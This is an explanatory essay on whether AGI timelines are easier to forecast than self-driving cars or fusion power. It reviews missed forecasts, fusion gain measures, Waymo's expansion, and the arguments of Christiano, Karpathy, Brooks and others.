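# Is AGI easier to forecast than self-driving cars or fusion power?

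## The three targets, and when a difference between them matters

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at the level of a skilled human. Some heads of AI laboratories expect it within a few years, while other forecasters think it is decades away. People who doubt the early dates often point to two older technologies, self-driving cars and fusion power. In the 2010s, carmakers announced that cars would be driving themselves by about 2020, and physicists have talked about generating electricity from nuclear fusion since the 1950s. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers, though they arrived later and in fewer places than carmakers had announced, and no fusion plant has supplied a grid.

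Any two technologies differ in hundreds of ways, and most of those differences don't affect whether a forecast comes true. So before we can judge the usual reply that AGI is a different sort of thing from a car or a reactor, we need to know what was predicted to happen by each date. Much of the disagreement over missed forecasts is about that.

### What would count as arrival

Under the definition above, a system counts as AGI if it could do the work, whether or not anybody employs it. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models drafted and human researchers checked, use a similar definition, under which AGI systems perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, use a far stricter one. They require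 AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less and is in use at scale, including in robot bodies. Self-driving cars that replaced every human driver would not meet this definition. They reach their figure of 0.4% by multiplying ten conditional probabilities, including 60% for cheap and capable robots and 46% for enough chips and electricity. A person could accept all ten probabilities and still expect AGI in the first sense by 2035.

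In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues reported that some leaders of AI laboratories put AGI one to four years away, that prediction markets and models based on computing trends centred on the 2030s, and that the latest large survey of AI researchers had a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task. The same survey's median for the full automation of labour was 2116. These forecasts span about ninety years, partly because people are forecasting different events.

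Self-driving has a tidier vocabulary. SAE International, the engineers' association that writes standards for the car industry, sorts driving automation into six levels:

- At Level 0 the human does all the driving.
- At Level 1 the car either steers or controls its speed.
- At Level 2 it does both, while a human watches the road the whole time and remains the driver.
- At Level 3 the car drives itself in certain conditions, and the person behind the wheel may look away but must take over when an alert sounds.
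- At Level 4 the car needs no human driver within set limits, which might be an area, a speed or a kind of weather.
- At Level 5 the limits go too, and the car can drive itself anywhere a person could.

The levels are defined by who is responsible for the driving and where, not by how well the car drives. A car that drives well for a thousand miles is still at Level 2 if someone has to watch it. The limits at Level 4 can be as narrow as anyone likes, so one shuttle circling a business park would make "Level 4 by 2021" come true, though few people who heard such forecasts had that in mind. The commercially important case is the robotaxi, a car for hire with no human driver in it, and every robotaxi service so far is at Level 4.

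A fusion reactor would join light atomic nuclei into heavier ones and capture the energy released. Most designs use deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, because that pair fuses most easily. The nuclei repel each other, so the fuel has to be heated to tens or hundreds of millions of degrees. At such temperatures it is a plasma, a cloud of loose nuclei and electrons. A plasma that touches a wall cools and damages the wall. Engineers therefore either hold it in magnetic fields, most often in a ring-shaped machine called a tokamak, or crush a pellet of fuel so quickly that it fuses before it can fly apart.

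Three quantities decide how well this works: the density of the fuel, its temperature, and the time for which it keeps its heat. Multiplied together they give the triple product, which IFP's *Will We Ever Get Fusion Power?* (2024), a history from the Institute for Progress, describes as a common measure of a reactor's performance. The arithmetic behind it is short. Take a cubic metre of plasma with *n* fuel nuclei in it, half deuterium and half tritium. They fuse at a rate of n²⟨σv⟩/4 per second, where ⟨σv⟩ measures how readily the two kinds react at temperature *T*. Each reaction produces a neutron, which escapes, and a helium nucleus, which stays behind and gives its energy ε to the plasma. Meanwhile the nuclei and electrons together hold 3nT of heat and lose it at a rate of 3nT/τ. Here τ is the energy confinement time, roughly how long the heat would last if it went on leaking at the present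 rate. Leaving aside the heat that the plasma radiates away, it keeps itself hot when the gain covers the loss:

n²⟨σv⟩ε/4 = 3nT/τ, which rearranges to nTτ = 12T²/(⟨σv⟩ε).

The left side of the second equation is the triple product. Physicists give the temperature in kiloelectronvolts (keV), where 1 keV is about 11.6 million degrees. Between roughly 10 and 20 keV, ⟨σv⟩ grows about as fast as T², so the right side hardly changes and a single number, around 3 × 10²¹ keV·s/m³, can serve as the threshold.

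The single number is misleading outside that temperature range. Wurzel and Hsu (2025), in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, warn that density and confinement time can be traded off against each other, but neither can be traded off against temperature. Their example is a shot on MagLIF, an experiment at Sandia National Laboratories, in which the triple product passed 10²¹. That would be about enough for breakeven in a tokamak at 20 keV, but the MagLIF fuel was much too cold, at 2.6 keV.

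The best machines are now compared by a simpler measure, scientific gain (Q), which is the fusion energy released divided by the energy delivered to the fuel. Q = 1 is scientific breakeven. Q counts only the energy that reaches the fuel, not all the energy the plant uses. Suppose a laser turns a tenth of its electricity into light, and a power plant turns 40% of its heat back into electricity. Then Q has to reach 25 before the plant can run its own laser. Reports of "net energy" from fusion nearly always mean Q above 1. Some older claims were weaker. In the 1990s, the European tokamak JET and Japan's JT-60U had gains of 1.14 and 1.2, but these were extrapolations to deuterium-tritium fuel, which those shots did not use. With that fuel, JET's two record shots for total energy, in 2021 and 2023, had gains of 0.33 and 0.37.

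As a forecasting target, fusion power goes beyond all of this. It means a plant that supplies more electricity to a grid than it draws and, for most purposes, can sell that electricity at a price buyers will pay.

### The dates that passed

The first plan for a fusion reactor was understandably optimistic. Physicists had gone from discovering nuclear fission to running a fission reactor in four years, and had developed the hydrogen bomb in less than three. Lyman Spitzer, who started the fusion programme at Princeton in 1951, expected to know within four years whether controlled fusion was possible. If it was, he expected a machine he called Model C to reach 100 million degrees within a decade and serve as a prototype power reactor. His calculations treated the particles in the plasma as independent, but the plasma behaved more like a turbulent fluid and leaked far faster than he had predicted.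 Model C eventually reached only one million degrees.

Turchi (2022), in *Fusion power's future*, looks back on sixty years in plasma physics and finds that the predicted wait for a reactor matched the age of the programmes. In the briefings he sat through, the reactor was ten years away when the programmes were ten years old, twenty years away when they were twenty, and so on. Turchi does not think this dooms fusion. Engineers used to make the same joke about electric rocket engines, and hundreds of spacecraft now use them.

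The best-known promises about self-driving cars came during a few years of enthusiasm. Ford said in August 2016 that it would have a Level 4 car in commercial ride-hailing service in 2021, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders recall several major car companies making similar claims. Elon Musk told Tesla's investors in April 2019 that the company would have over a million robotaxis on the road the next year.

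The other recent dates in the table below come from two fusion projects. ITER is a very large test tokamak that an international partnership is building in the south of France. Its managers compare their old and new schedules in a press summary, ITER (2024). Helion is an American company whose backers include Sam Altman of OpenAI. *Helion's shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (Neuhauser, 2026) traces how the company's stated goals have changed.

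| Who and when | What they said | What had happened by the date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spitzer, early 1950s | Prototype power reactor within a decade, if fusion proved possible | Plasmas still leaked too fast, and nobody knew whether that could change | IFP |
| ITER's designers, 1997 | Machine complete in 2008 | Construction of a smaller redesign had begun two years before | IFP |
| ITER, 2016 | First plasma in 2025 | Managers had already replaced the schedule; research now starts in 2034 | ITER |
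| Several large carmakers, 2016 | Level 4 cars in or near commercial use by 2021 | The carmakers had not delivered them | Allyn-Feuer and Sanders |
| Musk, 2019 | Over a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | Tesla had none, and its cars still needed a watching driver | Musk's talk to investors |
| Helion, 2021 | Net electricity from its Polaris prototype as soon as 2024 | None, then or since | Neuhauser |

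These misses are of different kinds. The verdict that the carmakers missed comes from Allyn-Feuer's account of his own forecasting record, in which he had bet against them. But Waymo, the self-driving company that Alphabet owns, opened driverless rides to the public in suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020, so Level 4 in the narrow sense did arrive by 2021. The carmakers still did not deliver what they had described.

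ITER's latest schedule delays the milestones that matter to physicists by three or four years. Full magnetic energy moves from 2033 to 2036, and the first operation with deuterium and tritium from 2035 to 2039. Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike* gives the delay as almost ten years, from 2025 to 2034, but those two dates mark different stages. The first plasma planned for 2025 was a brief, low-energy test of a half-finished machine, with years of assembly still to follow, whereas the 2034 date is for a more complete machine and 27 months of research. The project had already been delayed before this, since in 2006 it expected to be running by 2016.

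Some forecast dates were conditional on funding. In 1976 American fusion researchers drew up several programmes, each ending in a demonstration reactor. The best-funded would finish in 1990 and the least-funded in 2005. They also described what would happen if budgets stayed at their current level, a path since nicknamed "fusion never". In 1980 Congress passed an act calling for a demonstration reactor by 2000 but never provided the money, and after peaking in the 1980s American funding fell below even the "fusion never" level. The 1976 plan is hard to score as a failed forecast because no one paid for it. But anyone who took 1990 as an unconditional prediction was badly wrong, and forecasting a technology includes forecasting whether people will keep funding it.

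A table of misses cannot show how often builders miss. People remember broken promises and rarely compile the kept ones.

### Where both stand in late 2026

In September 2026 Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing its total to 14 cities (Compton 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In late October it was adding nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five areas within a week (Lambert 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, or about 357,000 a week, according to the state regulator's counts (Hubbard 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Nearly half of the miles had no passenger in the car, which is more relevant to the business than to how well the cars drive. Baidu,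 Pony.ai and WeRide run driverless taxis in Chinese cities, and Tesla began a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee on board.

The optimists of 2016 correctly predicted that Level 4 would arrive, but it spread more slowly than they expected. No one has achieved Level 5, and each of these services still operates only in specific areas.

One fusion machine has passed breakeven, the National Ignition Facility (NIF) at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. It fires 192 laser beams at a target that holds a small capsule of fuel. Its builders planned to finish it in 2002 for $2.1 billion, but finished in 2009 for $4 billion. Its Q first exceeded 1 in December 2022, at 1.5. In its best shot, in April 2025, the lasers delivered 2.08 megajoules. The laboratory's annual report, LLNL (2026), gives a record gain of 4.13 for that shot, which implies 8.6 megajoules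 of fusion energy. The previous record, from February 2024, was 5.2 megajoules. A Russian news report from late November 2026, *Учёные увеличили выход термоядерной реакции на установке NIF в 2,2 раза* (2026), still lists 8.6 megajoules as the record, and adds that the lasers consume considerably more energy than they deliver. NIF mainly serves nuclear weapons research, and nobody intends it to become a power plant.

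Among the private companies, Commonwealth Fusion Systems is probably the closest to a magnetic machine with Q above 1. Its tokamak, SPARC, relies on a new kind of superconducting magnet, which the company first proved at large scale in 2021. Writing for the company in *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*, Shankland (2026) says that engineers designed SPARC for Q above 10, so it could fall short of that and still pass 1. The argument is fair, but it comes from an interested party, and SPARC has not yet run. The company's chief science officer expects to switch it on in 2027 and connect a first power plant to the grid in the early 2030s, according to Khaleej Times' *US fusion firm orders record 10,000km of superconducting tape from Japan’s Fujikura* (2026).

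Helion's Polaris is running, and in February 2026 the company announced measurable fusion of deuterium and tritium at 150 million degrees, which it says is a first for a private machine (OKDIARIO, *Hasta 175 millones de dólares para fabricar chips en casa*). But Helion has reduced its stated aim for Polaris from "net electricity" to "demonstrating electricity from fusion", which requires only that some fusion energy end up as current. Helion says "net electricity" was poorly defined, though Neuhauser points out that it commonly means more electricity out than in. The company's first commercial plant is due to start "initial operations" in 2028 but will not reach full power before 2029 or 2030. Two plasma physicists published papers in 2026 that question whether the approach can work at all; Helion replies that it recovers energy far more efficiently than they assume.

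ITER has adopted its new schedule. Loarte, Pitts and colleagues (2025), who are on the project's staff, have rewritten the research plan to fit it, with experiments in ordinary hydrogen and deuterium before any tritium is used.

### When a difference counts

A difference between AGI and one of these technologies gives a reason to trust AGI dates more only if two things hold:

- (a) the difference bears on what delayed the other technology;
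- (b) it was absent there when people made the forecasts that failed.

To apply the first condition, we need to know what caused the delays. Fusion ran late mainly because plasmas behaved in ways nobody had predicted and budgets stopped growing. Politics added to the delays. Japan asked for a three-year pause before ITER's construction, and the United States left the project in 1998 and came back in 2003. For driving, Allyn-Feuer's explanation in 2016 was the "long tail" of unusual situations, each rare in itself, that a car eventually meets if it drives enough. If a feature of AGI has nothing to do with causes like these, fusion or driving would have run just as late with that feature, so it cannot explain why AGI should do better.

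The second condition matters because if fusion already had the feature in 1955, or self-driving had it in 2016, forecasters of the time could have cited it as a reason for confidence and would still have been wrong.

Forecasters' beliefs at the time matter as well as the facts. In 1957 British physicists announced that they had achieved fusion in a machine named ZETA. They withdrew the claim a few months later because they had mistaken a few stray fast particles for a hot plasma. In the meantime, people were basing forecasts on a success that fusion did not yet have. If earlier forecasters sincerely but mistakenly claimed an advantage for their own technology, the same advantage claimed for AGI may pass (b) on the facts and still deserve suspicion, since today's forecasters could be making the same mistake.

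Two made-up arguments show how the test works. Suppose someone says that AGI dates deserve more trust because a trained AI model copies exactly, so that once one copy works they all do. Fusion machines do not copy this way. In 1982 West German researchers accidentally found a way of running a tokamak that greatly improved its confinement. When Japan's JT-60 came online three years later, it could not reach that state, for reasons nobody understood, until its owners rebuilt it. The lack of exact copying delayed fusion, and fusion forecasters never had exact copying to rely on, so the argument passes both parts of the test. It justifies only a small shift, because one rebuild is minor compared with decades of instabilities and thin budgets. The same argument fails on (b) for self-driving cars, whose software copied just as exactly in 2016 and whose dates slipped anyway, so we have to test a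 difference against each precedent separately.

The argument that AI has attracted many of the ablest scientists of a generation fails on (b). The claim may well be true, and a shortage of talent would slow any technology down. But fusion also had very able scientists when its early forecasts went wrong, so the same argument would have sounded just as good in 1955. Spitzer worked on fusion in America, and Igor Tamm and Andrei Sakharov worked out the tokamak in the Soviet Union.

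## The case that AGI is a different kind of target

In July 2023 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, lost about a dozen bets on self-driving cars. In 2016 he had offered even odds that the public would be able to hail driverless cars in ten American cities by that month, but only Phoenix had a service that arguably met the terms. Losing made him a little more cautious about forecasts in general, but he thought people were drawing the wrong lessons from self-driving.

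### Why driving may be a poor guide

Driving is easy most of the time, and the important thing is to avoid mistakes in the rare moments when something goes wrong. Christiano thinks few jobs are like that. Drivers make a long run of snap decisions with no chance to review them, while a software engineer can test her code, think it over and fix what fails. When exceptional moments matter in such work, they tend to be opportunities to do something unusually good rather than dangers to avoid. So Christiano thinks people who conclude from self-driving cars that reliability will hold AI back everywhere are overgeneralizing from one example.

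Checking its own work could make an AI model much more reliable. Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that a model gets one programming task in ten wrong and its tests catch nine out of ten failures. It can redo the work that fails, so only about one bad result in a hundred gets through, and the other failures only add time. A car that misjudges one junction in ten can't go back and try again. The model's advantage depends on having good tests, and some work has none, such as setting a company's strategy, which may take years to fail.

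Christiano also argues that we don't know whether driving is harder for AI than engineering or science, and that it could easily be as hard. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, by contrast, treats driving as a lower bound on human-level intelligence, a problem AI ought to solve long before it can do engineering or science. Christiano is relying on Moravec's paradox. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that programmers could fairly easily get a computer to match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, but could hardly give it a one-year-old's ability to see and move around.

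Moravec's explanation was that sight and movement have been evolving for a very long time and abstract thought only recently. Erdil (2024) fills in the steps in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, while admitting that parts of the picture are speculative. The human genome holds around 400 megabytes of information, while a full description of the brain's connections would take something like 100 terabytes, so genes can set the brain's design and how it learns, but not what it knows. By Erdil's estimate, a brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations a second, or 10²³ to 10²⁵ over the roughly one billion seconds before the age of 30. Leading AI models already use at least that much computing, and far more data. If people still beat them at some tasks, people must have better learning algorithms for those tasks. Evolution would have had enough time and selection pressure to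 perfect such algorithms mainly for skills that are both ancient and vital to survival. Sight and movement qualify, but language and mathematics are too recent.

Erdil thinks Moravec's paradox surprises us because we judge how hard a task is by how much people differ at it. Seeing and walking seem easy because almost everyone does them similarly well, while mathematics seems hard because one mathematician can easily be ten times as productive as another. He expects AI to automate much of scientific research and software engineering before it can replace plumbers, car mechanics or surgeons.

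The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that Moravec's paradox describes a real pattern. In AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, he argues that nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks. Researchers take little interest in tasks that are easy for both people and machines, like tic-tac-toe, or hard for both, like predicting share prices. Ignoring those leaves only tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other, which are bound to look paradoxical. He adds that image recognition was a standard example of something hard for computers until it improved dramatically around 2012. And reasoning has come easily to computers only in closed domains such as chess, which, unlike law and science, have complete rules and give a program immediate feedback.

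This is more of a problem for Erdil than for Christiano. If the paradox has no predictive power, Erdil loses a reason to expect AI to master research before plumbing. But Christiano's argument only requires that we be unsure whether driving or engineering is harder for AI, and losing our one rule of thumb leaves us unsure.

The rest of Christiano's argument is about what people believed in 2016. He remembers that almost everyone he talked to thought a 50% chance of driverless cars by 2023 was too high, and the three who worked on the technology thought it was crazy. This is nearly the opposite of the usual story, in which everyone in technology thought driverless cars were just around the corner. The only evidence of wild optimism he can find is company valuations, which even a modest chance of success could justify, vague headlines, and Elon Musk's optimism. By contrast, the AI researchers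 he most respects thought his own forecast, a roughly 30% chance of transformative AI by July 2033, was too low. (Transformative AI here means systems with as much economic impact as cheap simulations of any human expert.) He saw no such contrast between the two technologies among investors, public intellectuals or the wider field of machine learning.

Asking three engineers is not a fair test of expert opinion, and somebody senior at the carmakers was willing to stand behind the dates the companies published. There is also a selection problem, because people who think AGI is close are more likely to spend their careers on it, and Christiano picked out the ones he respects. He says they have the best track records of the previous ten years, which would be a good reason to listen to them, but he doesn't give the records. Still, if he is right about 2016, self-driving is mainly a case of executives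 announcing dates that many engineers didn't believe, which would make it a weaker precedent against AGI forecasts that come from the engineers themselves.

Christiano did take one technical lesson from losing, which was that the gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough" was much bigger than he had guessed from academic benchmarks. He expects similar gaps throughout machine learning.

### What Karpathy granted and what he didn't

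In October 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel tried several such arguments on Andrej Karpathy in the episode *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. Karpathy worked at OpenAI in its early days and led self-driving at Tesla from 2017 to 2022. Around 2014 he took a perfect demonstration ride in one of Waymo's cars and thought the technology was very close. The years that followed left him unimpressed by demos and convinced that each further tenfold cut in errors takes as much work as the last.

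Patel raised the common explanation that self-driving took so long because mistakes on the road can do so much harm. He said a human driver makes a mistake about every 400,000 miles, or every seven years, and a coding agent that had to go seven years without one would be much harder to release. Karpathy replied that serious software has the same problem. He agreed that many tasks tolerate errors, including "vibe coding", in which someone asks an AI model for a program and pays little attention to the code. But a security flaw in a real product can leak the personal details of hundreds of millions of people. Patel then conceded that an AI model writing code nonstop would do seven years of human work in much less time, so at the same error rate it would cause disasters more often.

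Karpathy was talking about how much damage a mistake can do, while Christiano argued that an engineer can often catch the mistake first. Both could be right, in which case a lot depends on whether people can check AI's work as fast as AI produces it. Karpathy has since raised that worry himself. Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents* quotes him in October 2026 on the 722 manuscripts of frontier mathematics that mathematicians "may be poring over" for a while. He thinks people struggle to understand what thousands of agents produce when they work on one project.

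Patel next suggested that driving teams had to solve problems AI companies no longer face. The teams spent much of their time getting cars to perceive the road reliably and to have enough common sense for odd situations, such as a person waving traffic down. Language models, and similar models that also take in images, now have much of this ability from the start. If so, putting AI to work in a new profession might be like taking a working robotaxi to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years. Others add that driving teams for years combined many special-purpose modules with hand-written rules, so their slow progress may be a poor guide to how large models trained as a single system will progress.

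Karpathy agreed that a language model is a more general kind of intelligence, and that a special-purpose system may even be harder to build because it doesn't emerge from something larger. But he wasn't sure how much the models provide without further work. He thought they were still fallible, with many gaps to fill, and didn't think they generalised to new situations as well as Patel's comparison with a new city requires.

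Patel also pointed out that a car has to react immediately. He guessed that the models in cars have only tens of millions of parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts during training. One version of the language model Llama 3 has 70 billion. Carmakers can't simply use bigger models, partly because of the electricity they would need. Suppose a driving chip draws 36 watts. In ten hours it uses 0.36 kilowatt-hours, less than 1% of a 55 kilowatt-hour battery. If a hundred times as much computing needed a hundred times the power, it would use about two thirds of the battery. Karpathy roughly agreed with Patel, though he expected AI for office work to have some speed requirements too once companies served it on a huge scale. But I am not sure this difference explains the missed dates, since in 2016 nobody had a large model that could drive, even in a data centre.

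Karpathy conceded the most about the cost of copies. A company needs another car to add a robotaxi, but it needs only some computing time to serve another customer with an AI model, and it can spread the cost of training over all its customers. Karpathy agreed that "bits are a million times easier than anything that touches the physical world", and said he would expect industry to adopt purely digital AI much faster.

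That concession is about how quickly a working system spreads, which matters a great deal for revenue and for any definition of AGI that requires use at scale, such as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's. It matters less if AGI only has to be able to do the work. Cheap copies don't make a model more capable, though they could indirectly bring forward the date when AGI can do the work, by earning money and letting more people discover the model's faults.

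Karpathy disagreed that AI would avoid the other problems of self-driving. He expects it to face legal and insurance questions, to rely on hidden human operators helping remotely, and to meet its own version of the protesters who disable Waymo's cars by putting traffic cones on them. He also objected to calling self-driving a problem that took a decade, because he won't consider it solved until people no longer need driving licences.

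Some of Karpathy's doubts about language models soon became outdated. In October 2025 he said that AI agents "just don't work". By December he was leaving about 80% of his coding to them, up from 20% in November, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* (2026). He still found subtle conceptual errors and advised people to watch the agents closely. The change weakens his reply about gaps in the models, at least for programming, but doesn't affect what he said about law and insurance.

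Even before he changed his mind about agents, Karpathy thought AGI was only about ten years away. By AGI he means a system that can do any economically valuable task at least as well as a person. He called his forecasts five to ten times more pessimistic than those heard at AI parties in San Francisco. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Zvi Mowshowitz invites readers to do the arithmetic, which implies that the party guests expect AGI in one or two years. A person can therefore reject most of the differences Patel proposed and still expect AGI in the mid-2030s.

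### Why fusion looks more different still

A fusion reactor is a large machine whose parts must all work together. Engineers can test some parts separately, as Commonwealth Fusion Systems did with its magnet in 2021, but they only find out how the plasma behaves when they run the whole device. If the plasma doesn't behave as needed, they may need several more years to rebuild the machine before trying again. Until it works, the owners have no electricity to sell, because a reactor that produces less energy than it consumes can't supply a grid. An AI company, by contrast, can train a new model, find out within months where it fails, and charge customers for whatever it already does well.

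*AGI is at least as far away as Nuclear Fusion*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares the two and argues the opposite, that we should expect fusion first. Physicists understand the laws behind fusion, agree on a blueprint, and have tens of billions of dollars to build it. When the post was written, AI researchers had no agreed theory of how an AGI would work and no blueprint that most of them believed in, and their largest projects cost tens of millions.

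One reply was that fusion itself is easy, and people have been able to do it for about 70 years, but controlled fusion is hard. On this view, AGI has no comparable difficulty, because it sustains itself once someone achieves it, more like a nuclear bomb than a reactor. A counterpoint in the same reply was that fusion arises spontaneously in nature, whereas nobody has observed intelligence anywhere except on Earth.

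I think the image of the needle is useful, but not because of self-sustainment. Whether an AGI would keep itself going doesn't help us forecast when somebody will build the first one. The value of partial success is more relevant. A power reactor is useless until it has enough density, temperature and confinement all at once, while an AI model that can do only half of a job may already be worth paying for.

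Another reply reversed the post's first premise. Because physicists know the laws, they can work out how hard fusion is and rule out many approaches. Nobody can do that for AGI, which might be easier or harder than it looks. This seems right to me, but it supports a wide range of dates rather than an early date.

The replies also disputed how the costs of fusion and AI were compared. One set ITER's construction cost against everything AI researchers spend on chips over a similar period, instead of the cost of training one model. Companies have since put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI, so funding is no longer a reason to expect fusion first. The discussion of past forecasts was less conclusive. One person claimed that experts usually overestimate how long AI will take, and another answered that people have been predicting thinking machines too early since Charles Babbage, but neither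 counted how many forecasts had been too early or too late.

### The five differences as one argument

Together, these differences suggest a cycle. An AI model that falls well short of AGI can still do some useful work, so its makers can sell it and spend the income on more computing power, which gives them a better model to sell. No single regulator can stop this cycle by refusing a licence, and outsiders can track it by testing each new model. On this view, fusion never had such a cycle and self-driving cars had a much weaker one, so forecast dates for AGI deserve more trust than past forecast dates for self-driving cars and fusion power.

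Each of the five differences needs a premise of its own:

1. AGI's milestones are graded: AI gets there through many partly successful systems instead of one trial that either works or doesn't. The premise is that the time taken over earlier steps is a good guide to the time needed for the last ones. If most of the work comes at the end, a long series of successes may tell us very little about the date.

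2. AI earns revenue early. For this to matter, the income has to be large enough to keep paying for research, and customers have to go on buying while the models are still unreliable. Patel's point about cheap copies belongs here.

3. Progress follows compute. Here the premise is that more computing power will keep improving the abilities that AGI requires, including any that current tests miss, and that companies will be able to get the chips and electricity.

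4. No single regulator can hold AGI up. This helps only if regulators were an important cause of delay for the older technologies, and if governments don't create an equivalent approval for AI. It also leaves out the courts and insurers that Karpathy mentioned, who could slow AI down without any regulator at all.

5. Anyone can measure it. Members of the public can try many AI models for themselves, while very few people could inspect a prototype car or a tokamak. The premise is that outsiders can measure what matters for AGI, and that forecasters will move their dates when the results disappoint them. Karpathy trusts a demo more if he can interact with it, but he still wants to see the finished product in use.

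The first three largely depend on each other. If partial systems aren't useful, companies have little to sell, and if more compute stops producing better models, revenue won't lead to much progress. Christiano's arguments don't depend on the cycle. If driving is unusually unforgiving, or as hard as science, the delays to self-driving are weak evidence against early AGI dates even if all five premises are false.

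## The case that self-driving and fusion are fair precedents

Christiano thinks driving could be as hard for AI as science is. One of his opponents' arguments works however hard driving turns out to be. People can drive, so an AI that could do everything people do could drive too. AGI in that sense can't arrive before machines that can drive anywhere a person can.

### The argument from the easier task

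In May 2019, Brooks used this argument in *AGI Has Been Delayed* to set an earliest date for AGI. He took his date for driving from Chris Urmson, who had led Google's self-driving project and then ran the start-up Aurora. Urmson had said that driverless cars would join the roads slowly over the next 30 to 50 years, which gives 2049 to 2069. Brooks thought AGI would require a great deal more than driving does.

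Brooks went on to call a group of 18 experts wildly optimistic. Their average date for AGI was 2099, though he was one of the 18 and answered 2200. But 2099 is thirty years after the end of Urmson's range, so the argument from driving can't show that date is too early. That judgement depends on Brooks's estimate of how much harder everything else is than driving.

A reader of the essay objected that Urmson had meant something different. In other interviews that spring, Urmson expected small deployments within five years, followed by a phase-in lasting 30 to 50 years. Brooks replied, correctly, that the early deployments would not be Level 5, and that the tens of thousands of driverless cars Urmson had suggested would not be on the road by 2021. But if the 30 to 50 years describe how long the cars take to spread, we can't use them to predict when the first car will be able to drive anywhere.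 Applied to AGI, the same estimate would give an earliest date for its use in every workplace, but not for the first AGI.

Using a driving forecast to date AGI also assumes that the driving forecast is the more reliable of the two. Suppose a driving expert gives a 10% chance that cars will drive anywhere by 2040, while an AI forecaster gives a 40% chance of AGI by then. These figures are inconsistent, because an AGI could drive the cars. Brooks would cut the AGI figure to 10% or less. The AI forecaster could instead raise the driving figure to 40% or more, arguing that the expert had ignored the chance that AGI would solve driving. Either change makes the forecasts consistent, so choosing which figure to change takes evidence about which forecaster knows more.

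The argument also holds if, as Moravec's paradox suggests, tasks have no single order of difficulty. People can drive, so an AI that can do everything people can do must be able to drive, even if it learns that last. The paradox matters more if AGI only has to do *nearly* all cognitive work, because driving could be one of the few exceptions. AI might then do the work of lawyers and chemists while self-driving cars still couldn't operate in snowstorms.

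Self-driving has also progressed since 2019. Brooks wrote that year that no one had run autonomous vehicles on public roads without a safety person on board. He counted a service as an autonomous taxi only if it had no safety driver, took paying members of the public where they chose to go, and ran on ordinary streets. He correctly predicted that Tesla would have no such taxis at the end of 2020. Waymo met the three conditions near Phoenix in October 2020, unless help from remote staff disqualifies it.

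In 2018 Brooks also predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, grants that Waymo's service in San Francisco looks and feels like one, eight years earlier than he predicted. He doesn't count his prediction as simply wrong, because people still help the cars remotely and the cars stop in fewer places than human drivers do.

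Brooks relaxed that standard in the summer of 2026. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he agrees to count taxis with remote help when judging another of his forecasts, that fewer than 50 of the 100 biggest American cities will have driverless taxis before 2028. He expected Waymo to be in ten cities by the end of 2026 and didn't think it could reach five times as many in a year. Waymo was in 14 by September, so it would have to more than triple that number to reach 50. The forecast may well prove right, and Brooks points out that Waymo backed away from freeway driving in May after several safety incidents. But slow progress in self-driving is a reason to expect AGI to be delayed only until self-driving is achieved, so each new city weakens the argument a little.

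Tesla's experience gives sceptics a more technical version of the argument. Deep learning, which trains large neural networks on examples, usually improves with more data, and Tesla can collect huge amounts of driving data from its customers' cars. If Tesla still hasn't produced a car that drives everywhere, sceptics see little reason to expect similar methods to master every other job soon. Defenders answer that the computer in recent Teslas has only 16 gigabytes of memory, which limits the size of the model no matter how much data the company has. Sceptics reply that Tesla could put a $100,000 computer in a few test cars and would love to show off the result if they drove much better. That is reasonable, but Tesla's failure to show such a car is weak evidence that a larger model wouldn't work.

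Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also treat driving as a small part of the whole problem, and their probabilities show which steps they expect to be difficult. They give a 60% chance that somebody invents the algorithms by 2043 and, if that happens, a 40% chance that AI learns faster than people, who need years of practice and feedback to learn many skills. The chance of both is 24%. Multiplying that by 16% for running costs below $25 an hour, and by their figures for robots and for chips and power, leaves about 1%. The risks of regulation, caution by the AI itself, war, pandemics and depressions lower the estimate to 0.4%.

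"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" concedes that multiplying ten probabilities almost guarantees a low answer, but defends each one on the grounds that it already assumes the earlier steps succeed. Even if we accept all ten, the final probability is sixty times lower than the one for software, and most of that difference comes from cost, manufacturing and political trouble rather than doubts about what AI could do.

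### The argument from experience

Impressive demonstrations of self-driving began decades before Karpathy's faultless ride around 2014. He told Patel that Carnegie Mellon University had a truck driving itself in 1986. The next year, Brooks attended the conference where the engineer Ernst Dickmanns announced that his vehicle had driven itself on an autobahn near Munich at 90 kilometres an hour. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public 34 years after the Carnegie Mellon truck. Karpathy estimates that his five years at Tesla produced two or three more tenfold cuts in errors, with others still to come.

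Karpathy saw the same impatience in AI research. In OpenAI's early days he worked on an agent that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse. The agent learned by trial and error, but random clicking so rarely completes a task that it got hardly any rewards to learn from. Researchers now build much more competent agents on top of language models, which have already learned a good deal about web pages. He concludes that people kept trying to build the complete system before they had the parts, and he suspects that some parts are still missing.

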